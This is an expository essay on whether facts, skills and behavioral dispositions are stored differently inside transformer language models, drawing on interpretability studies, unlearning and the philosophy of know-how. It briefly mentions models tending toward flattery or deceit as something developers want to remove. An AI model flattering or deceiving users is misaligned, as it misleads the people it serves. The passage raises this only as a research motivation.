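# Whether factual knowledge and behavioral disposition differ in kind inside neural networks

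## Facts, skills and dispositions in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Such a model may learn that Paris is the capital of France, learn to write French, and develop a tendency to answer in French. The first is factual knowledge, the second is a skill, and the third is a behavioral disposition. The same few billion numbers encode all three, and the training procedure does not mark any of those numbers as knowledge or disposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that designers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to settle what it would mean for facts and dispositions to differ in kind, and then find out whether they do inside the network.

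A fact is declarative knowledge that a sentence can state. Researchers usually write it as a subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). A skill is the ability to carry out a procedure correctly on new inputs, whether or not the model tends to use it. To have the skill of writing French, a model must be able to produce correct sentences that its training text did not contain, not just recite a page of Flaubert. The line between fact and skill follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it), and a skill as defined here is competence.

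A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations when the model is able to act otherwise. A model that learned only French has no disposition to answer in French, because it can't answer in any other language. People who test AI systems often call dispositions "propensities". Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do.

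A model can have a fact, a skill or a disposition without the other two. A model trained only on English text could correctly complete "The capital of France is" but fail to write a paragraph in French. A model trained only on French books with every mention of Paris removed should write good French but have no information about the city. A small model with a little training on French replies might always answer in French but get the genders and verb endings wrong.

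The remaining case, a skill without the matching disposition, has measurements behind it. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-8B, a model from Meta that often slips into English when the user writes in another language. Given French prompts, it kept every line in French in 59.3% of its replies. A version with extra multilingual training managed 95.9%. One might suspect that the original model simply has too little French. But the researchers also located the point where each faulty reply first left the intended language and swapped in the single word-piece that the multilingual version would have produced there. The share of fully French replies rose to 84.0%, and one word-piece cannot supply a missing language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found much the same in Qwen3-8B,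 a model from Alibaba: at the moment of a slip, a candidate in the right language was among the model's top three 99.29% of the time. The ability was there and the tendency was too weak. (Nie and colleagues used software that identifies the language of a line and does not judge its grammar, so their figures speak to whether the model writes French, less to how well.)

Skills and dispositions also differ in how they bear on success at a task. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success rises with ability $\theta$:

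$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how steep the rise is, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a propensity needs a hill instead, because too much of it can do as much harm as too little:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

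Success is likely only between the lower limit $b_l$ and the upper limit $b_u$, and $A$ scales the curve's peak to 1. Their example is a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option is worth most on average (\$15, against \$10 and \$5), and both a very timid and a very reckless agent will miss it. Answering in French also has to be neither too rare nor too frequent, since it is right for a user who writes French and wrong for most who do not. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability, so on this account a skill is a limiting case of a propensity. This result is about test scores and doesn't show whether skills and propensities differ inside the network.

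### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position keeps its own vector, and every layer of the network adds to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

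A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which act in turn. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) writes the update of the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The MLP at position $i$ processes only that position, so information can move from one word to another only through attention, which reads from all positions up to $i$.

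Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head does two jobs with separate weights. The query and key weights (QK) compare the current position $i$ with every earlier position $j$ and give each a share of attention $A_{ij}$. The value and output weights (VO) determine what the head copies from those positions. The head then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are completely separable. In "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might use its QK weights to pick out "France" and its VO weights to copy the information that France is a country in Europe.

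The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each row of the first matrix works as a pattern detector, and the strength of the match determines how much of the corresponding column of the second matrix the MLP adds to the stream. A row and its column make up one neuron, and Llama3-8B has 14,336 neurons in every layer. The view that MLPs store facts as key-value associations is based on this pairing.

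After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The fact and the disposition look alike in these probabilities. The fact about Paris is a high probability for "Paris" after certain words, and the habit of answering in French is a high probability for French tokens throughout a reply. Researchers can't distinguish the two from output alone, so the dispute is about the network's interior.

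A transformer contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors that the model computes for one prompt and then discards. Knowledge that persists between conversations must therefore be stored in the weights, and whatever the model uses at a given moment must show up in the activations. Many researchers hold that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate one, which is to average the activations over examples that show the concept and subtract the average over examples that don't. For example, subtracting the average for English replies from the average for French replies would give a "French" direction, and adding it to the residual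 stream might push the model toward French. A direction is different from a component, such as an attention head. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a component as a place where computation happens and a feature as a variable that the activations represent. It treats any claim about a feature as a hypothesis about what the model uses.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and the model learns most of its geography and French at this stage. Post-training uses example conversations and rewards for preferred replies to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on narrower data, and it may update all the weights or only some. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove particular knowledge or behavior. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that this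 use of the word "unlearning" is too broad. They would keep it for cases where someone specifies a set $F$ of training examples within the full data $D$, and the changed model is (approximately) indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Teaching a model to reply "I don't know" does not meet that standard.

Developers want to remove both hazardous knowledge and tendencies such as flattery or deceit, but it is unclear how well methods for removing knowledge will work on tendencies. A technique that finds and overwrites an association might work on both if a network stores tendencies much as it stores facts. Otherwise, it could delete the model's knowledge about flattery without stopping the model from flattering people. Even facts are hard to remove. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying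 that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. They also note that paraphrasing, changing the language or a little fine-tuning often brings back supposedly forgotten content. Identifying which training examples would have to be removed is even harder for a tendency than for a fact.

### Four tests for a difference in kind

"Do they differ in kind?" can mean at least four things, and a given experiment seldom bears on all of them.

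Facts and dispositions might differ in format, meaning the form in which the network encodes them. A fact might be a link from one specific pattern to another, active only when, for example, France is the topic, while a disposition might be a single direction that slightly shifts every reply. Or both might be links of the same sort, as one would expect if a disposition is knowledge of how a persona acts.

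A difference in kind can mean that facts and dispositions depend on different parts of the network. For example, facts might depend on MLPs and dispositions on attention, or facts on middle layers and dispositions on late ones.

Another way to test for a difference is to compare how a model learns facts and tendencies. It might learn facts from sentences that state them, but tendencies only from text that shows the behavior. For example, a model could be trained on thousands of replies in French or on a document stating that it answers in French. These are different kinds of training data, though both might produce the same habit.

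Another test is separability, or whether a model's factual knowledge can change while its behavioral dispositions stay the same, and vice versa. This test matters most to anyone trying to repair a model.

A positive result on one test does not imply a positive result on another. Where something is stored does not determine its format, because all components write into the same residual stream. One MLP layer can hold entries in quite different formats, and the same format can recur across many layers. How something is learned does not determine where it is stored, either. A French sentence about Paris supplies both a fact and some practice in French grammar, and the two may end up in different weights.

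Separability is the easiest evidence for a difference in kind to overrate. Nie and colleagues picked out the 100 MLP neurons whose influence on language slips fell most after multilingual training, and set their activations to zero. For French prompts, this raised the share of lines in the correct language from 63% to 83%. Averaged over languages, scores fell only from 46.4 to 44.9 on a test of logical inference and from 98.4 to 98.2 on a test of sentiment. The intervention changed a tendency a good deal and two abilities very little, but model editing can also change one fact without changing another, even though both are the same kind of thing. To support a difference in kind, dispositions would have to be more cleanly separable from facts than facts are from one another.

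Where a network stores information also does not predict which interventions will disrupt its recall. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a small transformer memorize random sequences, then taught it a new procedure while letting only one group of weights change. The MLPs were the preferred store for the sequences. Yet updating only the MLPs preserved 28% of the memorized material, while updating only the VO weights preserved 19%, so the losses alone would wrongly suggest that the VO weights were the preferred store. The researchers' explanation is that the model uses the VO weights to access what the MLPs hold, so changing them can make intact memories unreadable.

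### Double dissociation

Much of the evidence on place and separability comes from dissociations, which neuropsychologists first used to study patients with brain damage. A double dissociation means that one intervention harms A more than B and another harms B more than A. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because B may just be the easier task and survive any damage better. In the classic human case, which Peng and colleagues take as their model, amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed text but had no memory of the practice sessions. Patients with damage to the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain, remembered their sessions but failed to learn the habit-like task they had practiced.

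People usually infer that A and B rely on separate systems. McClelland and Lupyan built a counterexample in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. They trained a small network with a single pathway to form the past tense of both regular English verbs (like, liked) and exceptional ones (go, went). Then they trained it again under two different handicaps.

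| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed before training | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending missed 60% of the time in training | 38% | 97% |

The pattern is a textbook double dissociation within a single system. Exception verbs depend on particular combinations of sounds, which a sparse network has trouble picking up, while regular verbs depend on hearing the ending. Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) reports a similar split between concrete and abstract words after damage to a network with no separable components.

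Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes those found in a single-mechanism network as the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network in enough random ways, some of the damage will impair A more and some will impair B more. People who study transformers have an advantage over neurologists here because they can repeat the same kind of damage on copies of the same model and average the results.

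*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) finds that damage to attention and damage to MLPs impair language in reliably different ways across models. However, it treats each result as a stress test of the model's behavior, not as evidence of what the damaged part normally does. Even a clean double dissociation between facts and dispositions would leave open whether the two differ in format, because the two kinds of verb in the past-tense network used the same connections but placed different demands on them.

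## Knowing that, knowing how and being disposed

Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, presented his distinction between knowing that and knowing how in a 1945 address to the Aristotelian Society and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that people act intelligently by first considering truths and then putting them into practice. Philosophers and psychologists still cite him when they treat knowing that and knowing how as different in kind. His argument is weaker than its fame suggests and has little bearing on behavioral tendencies.

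### Ryle's regress

Ryle's main objection was that the legend leads to an infinite regress. Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct the argument, but one version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has three premises:

- Whoever performs an action employs her knowledge of how to perform it.
- Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition.
- To employ knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate that proposition.

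Suppose a chess player castles. She uses her knowledge of how to castle, which on the intellectualist view is knowledge of a proposition, for instance that the king moves two squares toward the rook. To use that knowledge, she has to contemplate the proposition. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to contemplate, and this would be knowledge of another proposition, which she must contemplate too. She would have to contemplate infinitely many propositions before she could castle. People do castle, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the premise that knowing how consists in knowing a proposition.

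His critics rejected one of the other premises. The premise about actions is plausible only for intentional ones. A clumsy person who trips doesn't use any knowledge of how to tumble, although a clown who tumbles on purpose does. With that restriction, the regress stops as soon as someone contemplates a proposition without intending to. A driver who brakes for a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she doesn't set out to contemplate it. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) suggested that the contemplation might be intentional but unconscious. That is possible, but it is hard to see why it should happen every time anyone uses knowledge.

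The premise about contemplation is just as doubtful. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room acts on her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without putting that thought into words, even silently. A person can therefore apply a proposition without a further deliberate act. Similarly, when a vector matches a row of the first matrix in a transformer's MLP, the layer adds the corresponding column of the second matrix to the residual stream, with no separate step for deciding whether to consult the association. The regress therefore gives no reason to deny that a network's skills might consist of stored facts.

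Some of Ryle's defenders have tried to repair the argument by replacing contemplation with a weaker requirement, that whoever employs knowledge of a proposition must know how to employ it. Jason Stanley replies that the same requirement would then apply to know-how, so Ryle would face a regress of his own. Brian Weatherson instead drops the restriction to intentional actions. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot has done something intelligent, though she didn't intend to remember. If using the right truth at the right moment takes know-how, the regress returns. Intellectualists can answer that her remembering is only evidence of know-how and need not have been guided by it.

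Ryle adapted another regress argument from Lewis Carroll, and this one is harder to answer. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this and still doesn't see it. More truths of this sort won't help, and Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to perform an operation. One reply is that a student who can't take the step never understood the word "if", but that depends on a disputed theory of meaning. The argument also applies to language models, because even if a training text states a rule of logic, some part of the network has to carry out the step from premises to conclusion. So not everything in a working mind or network can be a stored statement, though many skills still might be.

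Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that most readers misidentify Ryle's target. On Small's reading, Ryle was attacking the assumption that a bodily movement counts as intelligent only because an inner mental event caused it. Explaining the movement by an inner state of know-how instead of an inner proposition would repeat the mistake. If Small is right, Ryle's work gives little support to the idea that a head or a network has separate stores for facts and skills.

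### Know-how as knowledge of a fact

For about fifty years most philosophers took Ryle's distinction for granted. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued, starting from grammar, that know-how is a kind of knowing that. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a proposition that answers the question "where?". By the same analysis, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way $w$, that $w$ is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

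This can't be the whole account, because Hannah might watch John ride past while he calls out, truthfully, that this is a way for her to ride too. She would then know of a way to ride but would still fall off. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that she must think of $w$ under a "practical mode of presentation". Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, retells the case they use to explain the phrase. John sees a man with burning trousers through what he takes to be a window, but it is a mirror and the trousers are his own. He believes that the man he sees has burning trousers, but he does not believe that he himself does. On Stanley and Williamson's theory, both are beliefs in the same proposition, and they differ in how John thinks of it. Riding is supposed to be similar, in that the cyclist and the spectator know the same truth but only the cyclist thinks of it practically.

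Many critics find the added clause obscure, and some suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that even with the clause, knowing a truth about swimming falls short of knowing how to swim. Stanley later tried to replace the clause with the requirement that $w$ be a way the person could act given her present physical state. Glick's counterexample, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims but whose body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim, but she would still drown if she tried.

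Carlotta Pavese makes the idea more precise by comparing practical thinking to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that the system can already execute, so anyone who represents swimming this way can do every part of it. This is probably the most useful version of the idea for studying networks. Even if knowing how to swim is knowledge of a truth, it has a program-like form that knowledge of the fact about Paris lacks. Facts and skills could therefore belong to one philosophical category and still differ in format inside the network.

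The grammatical argument also has a problem, because other languages express knowing how differently. In French, "Marie sait nager" is literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for such cases, *umet'*, which never introduces a that-clause. Intellectualists have answers, but English grammar looks like weak evidence about minds and even weaker evidence about transformers.

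Ryle also thought that people acquire the two kinds of knowledge differently: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." If Mark tells John that Turin is in northern Italy, John comes to know it, but if Mark tells him how to swim, John still doesn't know how to swim. Intellectualists reply that a learner may pick up a practical answer piece by piece, and that telling fails to pass on some ordinary factual knowledge too. For example, a juror who hears about a murder doesn't gain the eyewitness's knowledge of it. The reply shows that slow learning through practice is compatible with intellectualism, but it doesn't refute Ryle's observation. Researchers can test that observation on language models by training them on statements or on examples.

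### The ski instructor and the pianist

If know-how is an ability, as people usually take Ryle to have held, then nobody can know how to do something she can't do. Stanley and Williamson offered two counterexamples. A ski instructor may know how to perform a complex stunt that she can't perform herself, and a master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. When John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright described such a ski instructor, Pat, to 190 participants, 81% said both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

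Barker argues that the example of the instructor doesn't support intellectualism. "Pat knows how to do the stunt" can mean that he knows how one does it or that he knows how he himself could do it. The intellectualist definition concerns the second kind of knowledge, which Pat seems to lack. If he has severe arthritis, there is no way for him to do the stunt, so he can't know of one. If his skis have just been broken for years, there is a way, but he also has the ability and lacks only the equipment. Bengson and Moffett contrast Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who knows the mechanics of every stunt, and hold that only Pat's knowledge is the kind that could guide a performance. Barker replies that Albert's could too, since a skier might think "contract this muscle now" on the way down. On his view, either both men know how to do the stunt or neither does. Ryle had written that knowing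 how to advise people about an activity is different from knowing how to do it.

The pianist is a harder case. Defenders of the ability view say that she keeps her general ability and has lost only the circumstances for using it, while intellectualists say that she keeps a piece of knowledge. Barker concludes that in all such cases the person either lacks know-how in the relevant sense or has the ability as well. If the pianist knows only of a way in which she used to play, she no longer knows how to play. If she knows how to play with hands, then arguably she is still able to play with hands. The small transformer that Peng and colleagues trained was in a similar position when changes to its VO weights made intact memories unreadable. Whether we would say that it still knew the sequences also depends on what we mean by knowing.

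So on both accounts the instructor probably lacks know-how, and whether the pianist has it depends on how one describes the task. Stanley and Williamson even concede that thinking practically of a way of acting entails having certain complex dispositions. Brandt (2025), in *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, argues more generally that the two positions contrast less clearly than philosophers assume. He attributes this to Stanley and Williamson's failure to give a clear and meaningful account of know-how, which he traces to a style of philosophical analysis that Ryle practiced early on and later abandoned. Intellectualists would surely reject the blame, but the diagnosis fits the two cases well. A researcher can't infer from either theory whether facts and skills differ inside a network.

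### Skills and facts in amnesia

Psychologists turned the distinction into a claim about memory systems. Declarative memory holds facts and events, and procedural memory holds skills. In 1980, Cohen and Squire appealed to Ryle when discussing amnesic patients who had learned mirror reading.

The best-known amnesic patient was H.M. Surgeons removed the hippocampus and neighboring tissue on both sides of his brain to relieve his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form no new memories of facts or events. Yet he improved over ten trials at tracing a five-pointed star while seeing only its reflection in a mirror. His case alone is a single dissociation. Knowlton and others completed the double dissociation in 1996 with the neostriatal patients, who were impaired at learning a habit-like task but could still form new memories of facts and events.

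Several philosophers use these findings against intellectualism. They argue that propositional knowledge is in the declarative system and motor know-how is in a distinct procedural system, so some know-how isn't propositional. The argument is weakest in assuming that motor know-how is entirely procedural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that H.M. couldn't do the tracing task intentionally on any trial until someone told him again what it was. He therefore needed declarative information to perform the task, though he didn't have to retain it between trials. The findings still support the more modest conclusion that declarative knowledge isn't all there is to a motor skill. Some intellectualists accept this, while others hold that the procedural part is a precondition of know-how rather than part of it.

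Knowledge may also move between separate systems. In ACT-R, a theory of how people acquire cognitive skills, a learner first stores a worked example as a declarative structure and consults it for each new problem. With practice, she forms general rules and stops consulting the example. If this is right, a lesson first stored as a fact can later become a skill, so where it is stored may depend on the stage of learning.

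### Know-how without the tendency

Knowing how to do something is different from being disposed to do it. Most adults know how to lie, in that they can invent a plausible story and keep it consistent under questioning. An honest witness has this know-how but no tendency to use it. People often overlook this difference when they extend the above conclusions about facts and skills to behavioral tendencies.

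A person can also have a tendency without the know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by Katherine Hawley in which Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes, she taps on the packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She annoys Joe whenever she tries to, but she doesn't know how to annoy him.

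The word "disposition" makes the two easy to confuse. Stanley and Williamson ascribe to Ryle the view that know-how is an ability and that an ability is a complex of dispositions. Those dispositions have roughly this form:

$$\text{if } S \text{ tries to do } \varphi, \text{ then } S \text{ succeeds}$$

A behavioral tendency has another:

$$\text{in circumstances } C, \text{ } S \text{ does } \varphi \text{ although } S \text{ could do otherwise}$$

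The first formula assumes that the person tries, while the second is about whether she tries at all. An honest witness who is able to lie but would not do so in court satisfies the first and fails the second. Ryle would not have objected to this distinction. Small shows that he worried throughout his book about separating the exercise of a skill from the "blind" and "automatic" workings of pure habit, and that he separated them by pointing to the care a skilled person takes over what she is doing. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that many philosophers simply confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. In work on language models, it is equally easy to confuse being able to do something with being inclined to do it, because a test records only what the model produced.

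Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how therefore does not separate facts from behavioral tendencies. Even if the distinction is sound and a network stores facts and skills in different parts, a tendency to flatter could be in either part or in both. And if the distinction is unsound, that tendency need not be any more like a fact.

Evidence about skills might still be evidence about tendencies, if one system handles everything that isn't declarative. Skills and habits both come from practice, and psychologists use "procedural" broadly enough to cover things nobody would call know-how, such as finding a face attractive. The patient studies don't settle whether there is one such system. Mirror reading and the habit-like task each had right answers, and researchers looked at whether patients improved. Neither task measured what a patient was inclined to do when several options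 were open and none was an error. Ability and inclination can differ in a network as well, as in Llama3-8B, which could write French but often slipped into English.

### Belief as a set of dispositions

A challenge also comes from the other direction, since facts, at least as a mind holds them, may already be dispositions. Dispositionalists about belief think that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. On Robert Stalnaker's well-known account, a person who believes that $p$ is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires, whatever they are, in a world where $p$ and her other beliefs are true. The belief is therefore tied to a whole pattern of behavior rather than to any single response. If she believes that Paris is the capital of France, she answers "Paris" when she wants to win a quiz and "Lyon" when she wants to mislead a tourist.

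Stalnaker uses a dispositional account of belief to defend a modest intellectualism about know-how. Ball players follow a high ball by jumping their gaze ahead of it, but they think they are watching it the whole time. If believing something requires being ready to acknowledge it, they do not believe that this is a way to catch the ball. On the dispositional account they do, because they reliably act as if it is. This makes know-how knowledge of a truth, but only because knowing a truth is itself a matter of what people are disposed to do.

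One of several objections to this view is that a belief produces behavior only together with desires and other beliefs, as the example of the tourist shows. Belief therefore can't be defined in terms of behavior without mentioning desire, nor desire without mentioning belief. Dispositionalists can define the two together, but then they can no longer assign each belief its own set of behaviors.

The case of Susie raises another difficulty. She wants to annoy Joe and is disposed to tap, and tapping would satisfy her desire in a world where tapping annoys him. If a disposition of that kind were enough for belief, she would believe that tapping annoys Joe, and she plainly doesn't. The argument about ball players avoids this result because the catching is intentional by stipulation. But many philosophers explain intentional action as action guided by a belief about means, so the stipulation may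 presuppose the belief that the argument should explain.

Another objection is that two systems can have the same outward dispositions but work very differently inside. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. It would talk as though it believed that Paris is the capital of France, but few people would say it did. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models aren't literally like this, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount. Still, Block's example suggests that being disposed to say the right things is not enough for belief.

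Under dispositionalism, whether a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France depends on its responses to many prompts, so researchers could investigate its beliefs without examining the network's internals. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend something close to this. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, they argue that people reliably and literally describe models as answering questions, and that ascribing answers requires ascribing the beliefs and intentions that make sense of them. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious. They find good evidence of internal representations, but models often give different answers when the prompt changes, which counts against stable beliefs. This instability is especially damaging to the case for belief if dispositionalism is true. Someone who thinks belief is an inner state can say that the model has the belief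 but sometimes fails to express it, whereas a dispositionalist must either find a steadier pattern in the varying answers or stop ascribing the belief.

Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein argue that good behavior isn't enough to establish a belief-like state. They propose four demanding conditions: the state should be accurate, it should be coherent with the model's other states, one method should decode it across different subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. In one test, they took probes (simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations) that had learned to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

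Even if dispositionalism is right and believing a fact is nothing but a set of dispositions, those dispositions can be accurate or inaccurate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies the four conditions to representations of emotion in language models and finds that accuracy has no direct counterpart there. An emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation, but it isn't true or false. Similarly, a tendency to answer in French may or may not suit the user, but it isn't true or false either. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, while desires are satisfied when the world comes to match them. However, this is a difference in the standard that applies to the dispositions, and it need not correspond to a different format or different layers in a network.

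### Tacit knowledge

Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge is a middle position between dispositionalism, which looks only at behavior, and the view that knowledge is something like a stored sentence. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this account to transformers.

Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An expert system has explicit knowledge when it looks up the line "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to both the rule "pointy ears, so cat" and the rule "slitted pupils, so cat". If all the cats in the pictures have both features, the network's performance on them doesn't reveal which rule describes its workings. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that produces the behavior, but people need not be able to read a rule directly off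 that structure.

Davies set three conditions. Budding illustrates them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must have meanings by which they can be sorted. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" belong together because both depend on the same fact.

*Causal systematicity.* The processing must mirror this grouping. One mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, must produce "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and another must produce "Berlin" for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorized each sentence separately would give the same answers but would not meet this condition. Intervening on the network distinguishes the two cases, because altering a common factor changes the answers to all the Eiffel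 Tower sentences, while altering one memorized link changes only one answer.

Syntactic structure requires all inputs in a group to share some physical property that triggers the right mechanism. For example, the same unit might be active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up.

Davies thought that neural networks would not meet his requirement of syntactic structure. In the networks he had in mind, "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single property is common to all inputs about coffee. Budding proposes a weaker condition, that a transformer map inputs with similar meanings to neighboring vectors, which then receive similar processing. She attributes this mapping to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. This layer can be only part of the explanation, though. Millière and Buckner describe a token's vectors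 as starting out generic and taking in context layer by layer. The word "coffee" therefore starts with much the same vector in both phrases, which is close to what Davies asked for. But two paraphrases that share no words have nothing in common at that stage, so later layers must make their vectors similar.

Evidence on causal systematicity comes mainly from experiments in which researchers overwrite one factual association in an MLP, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The change usually carries over to paraphrases and leaves unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the edit had reached a common factor. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits fail to spread or spread too far, the experiments used an early model, and other researchers found that edits at different locations work about as well, which casts doubt on the common factor's location. She also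 sets aside whether "knowledge" is the right word. Knowing the capital of France would ordinarily require concepts of France and of a capital, which none of Davies's conditions guarantees.

The conditions aren't specific to facts, either. If the inputs are all prompts in French and the outputs are all replies in French, one can ask whether a single mechanism produces the match or whether the model has separate links for recipes, greetings and legal questions that happen to agree. The results from Nie and colleagues suggest something in between, since a single intervention, switching off 100 neurons, made Llama3-8B slip out of French much less often but didn't stop it altogether. By this test, a tendency could be tacit knowledge in the same sense as knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location, or it could be a loose collection of habits that observers have given one name. Zare similarly argues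 that anyone who claims a model has values needs evidence that the disposition remains stable when the inputs and incentives change, not just approved outputs.

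## Facts as key-value associations

Budding's evidence for common factors came from experiments in which researchers overwrite one fact inside an MLP. They assume that the MLP works as a memory and stores a fact as a key-value association, in which an input pattern (the key) triggers an output pattern (the value). Facts would differ in kind from dispositions if only facts had this format, but the format is general enough to hold almost anything. The key-value account of facts has also had a serious competitor since 2026.

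### The MLP as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, although most research had looked at attention. Leaving out constant terms, they wrote the MLP as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token position, and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The rows $k_i$ of $K$ are the keys, or the patterns the neurons detect, and the rows $v_i$ of $V$ are the values they write. Researchers had already designed a "neural memory" with nearly the same formula. In that design the match strengths must add up to 1, so a larger strength for one memory leaves less for the others. An MLP has no such limit, and hundreds of its memories can contribute at once.

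Geva and colleagues studied what the memories contain in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer at random and collected the 25 training passages that best matched each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often shared only a final word, such as "substitutes". In the higher layers, they more often shared a topic or a meaning, such as being about television shows or ending in a time range.

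None of these patterns is a fact, since a pattern such as "military passages that end in 'base'" is neither true nor false. The values are also harder to interpret than the word "memory" suggests. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that had followed the key's best-matching passage. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the agreement rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. In about 68% of cases or more, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it. Because a layer's output blends many memories, a neuron is seldom a record that someone could look up.

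### How a model recalls a fact

Later researchers applied the idea to facts by tracing the whole process of recall, which *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", an early attention layer gathers the pieces of the name at its last token. The MLPs at that position then add information about the subject to the residual stream, a step called subject enrichment. Finally, a late attention layer selects the information needed to complete the prompt and copies it to the end of the text, a step called attribute extraction.

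Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so when the model processes "Needle" it has no information about whether the sentence will go on to the tower's city, height or architect. The MLPs therefore have to supply several attributes, and the model selects the relevant one later.

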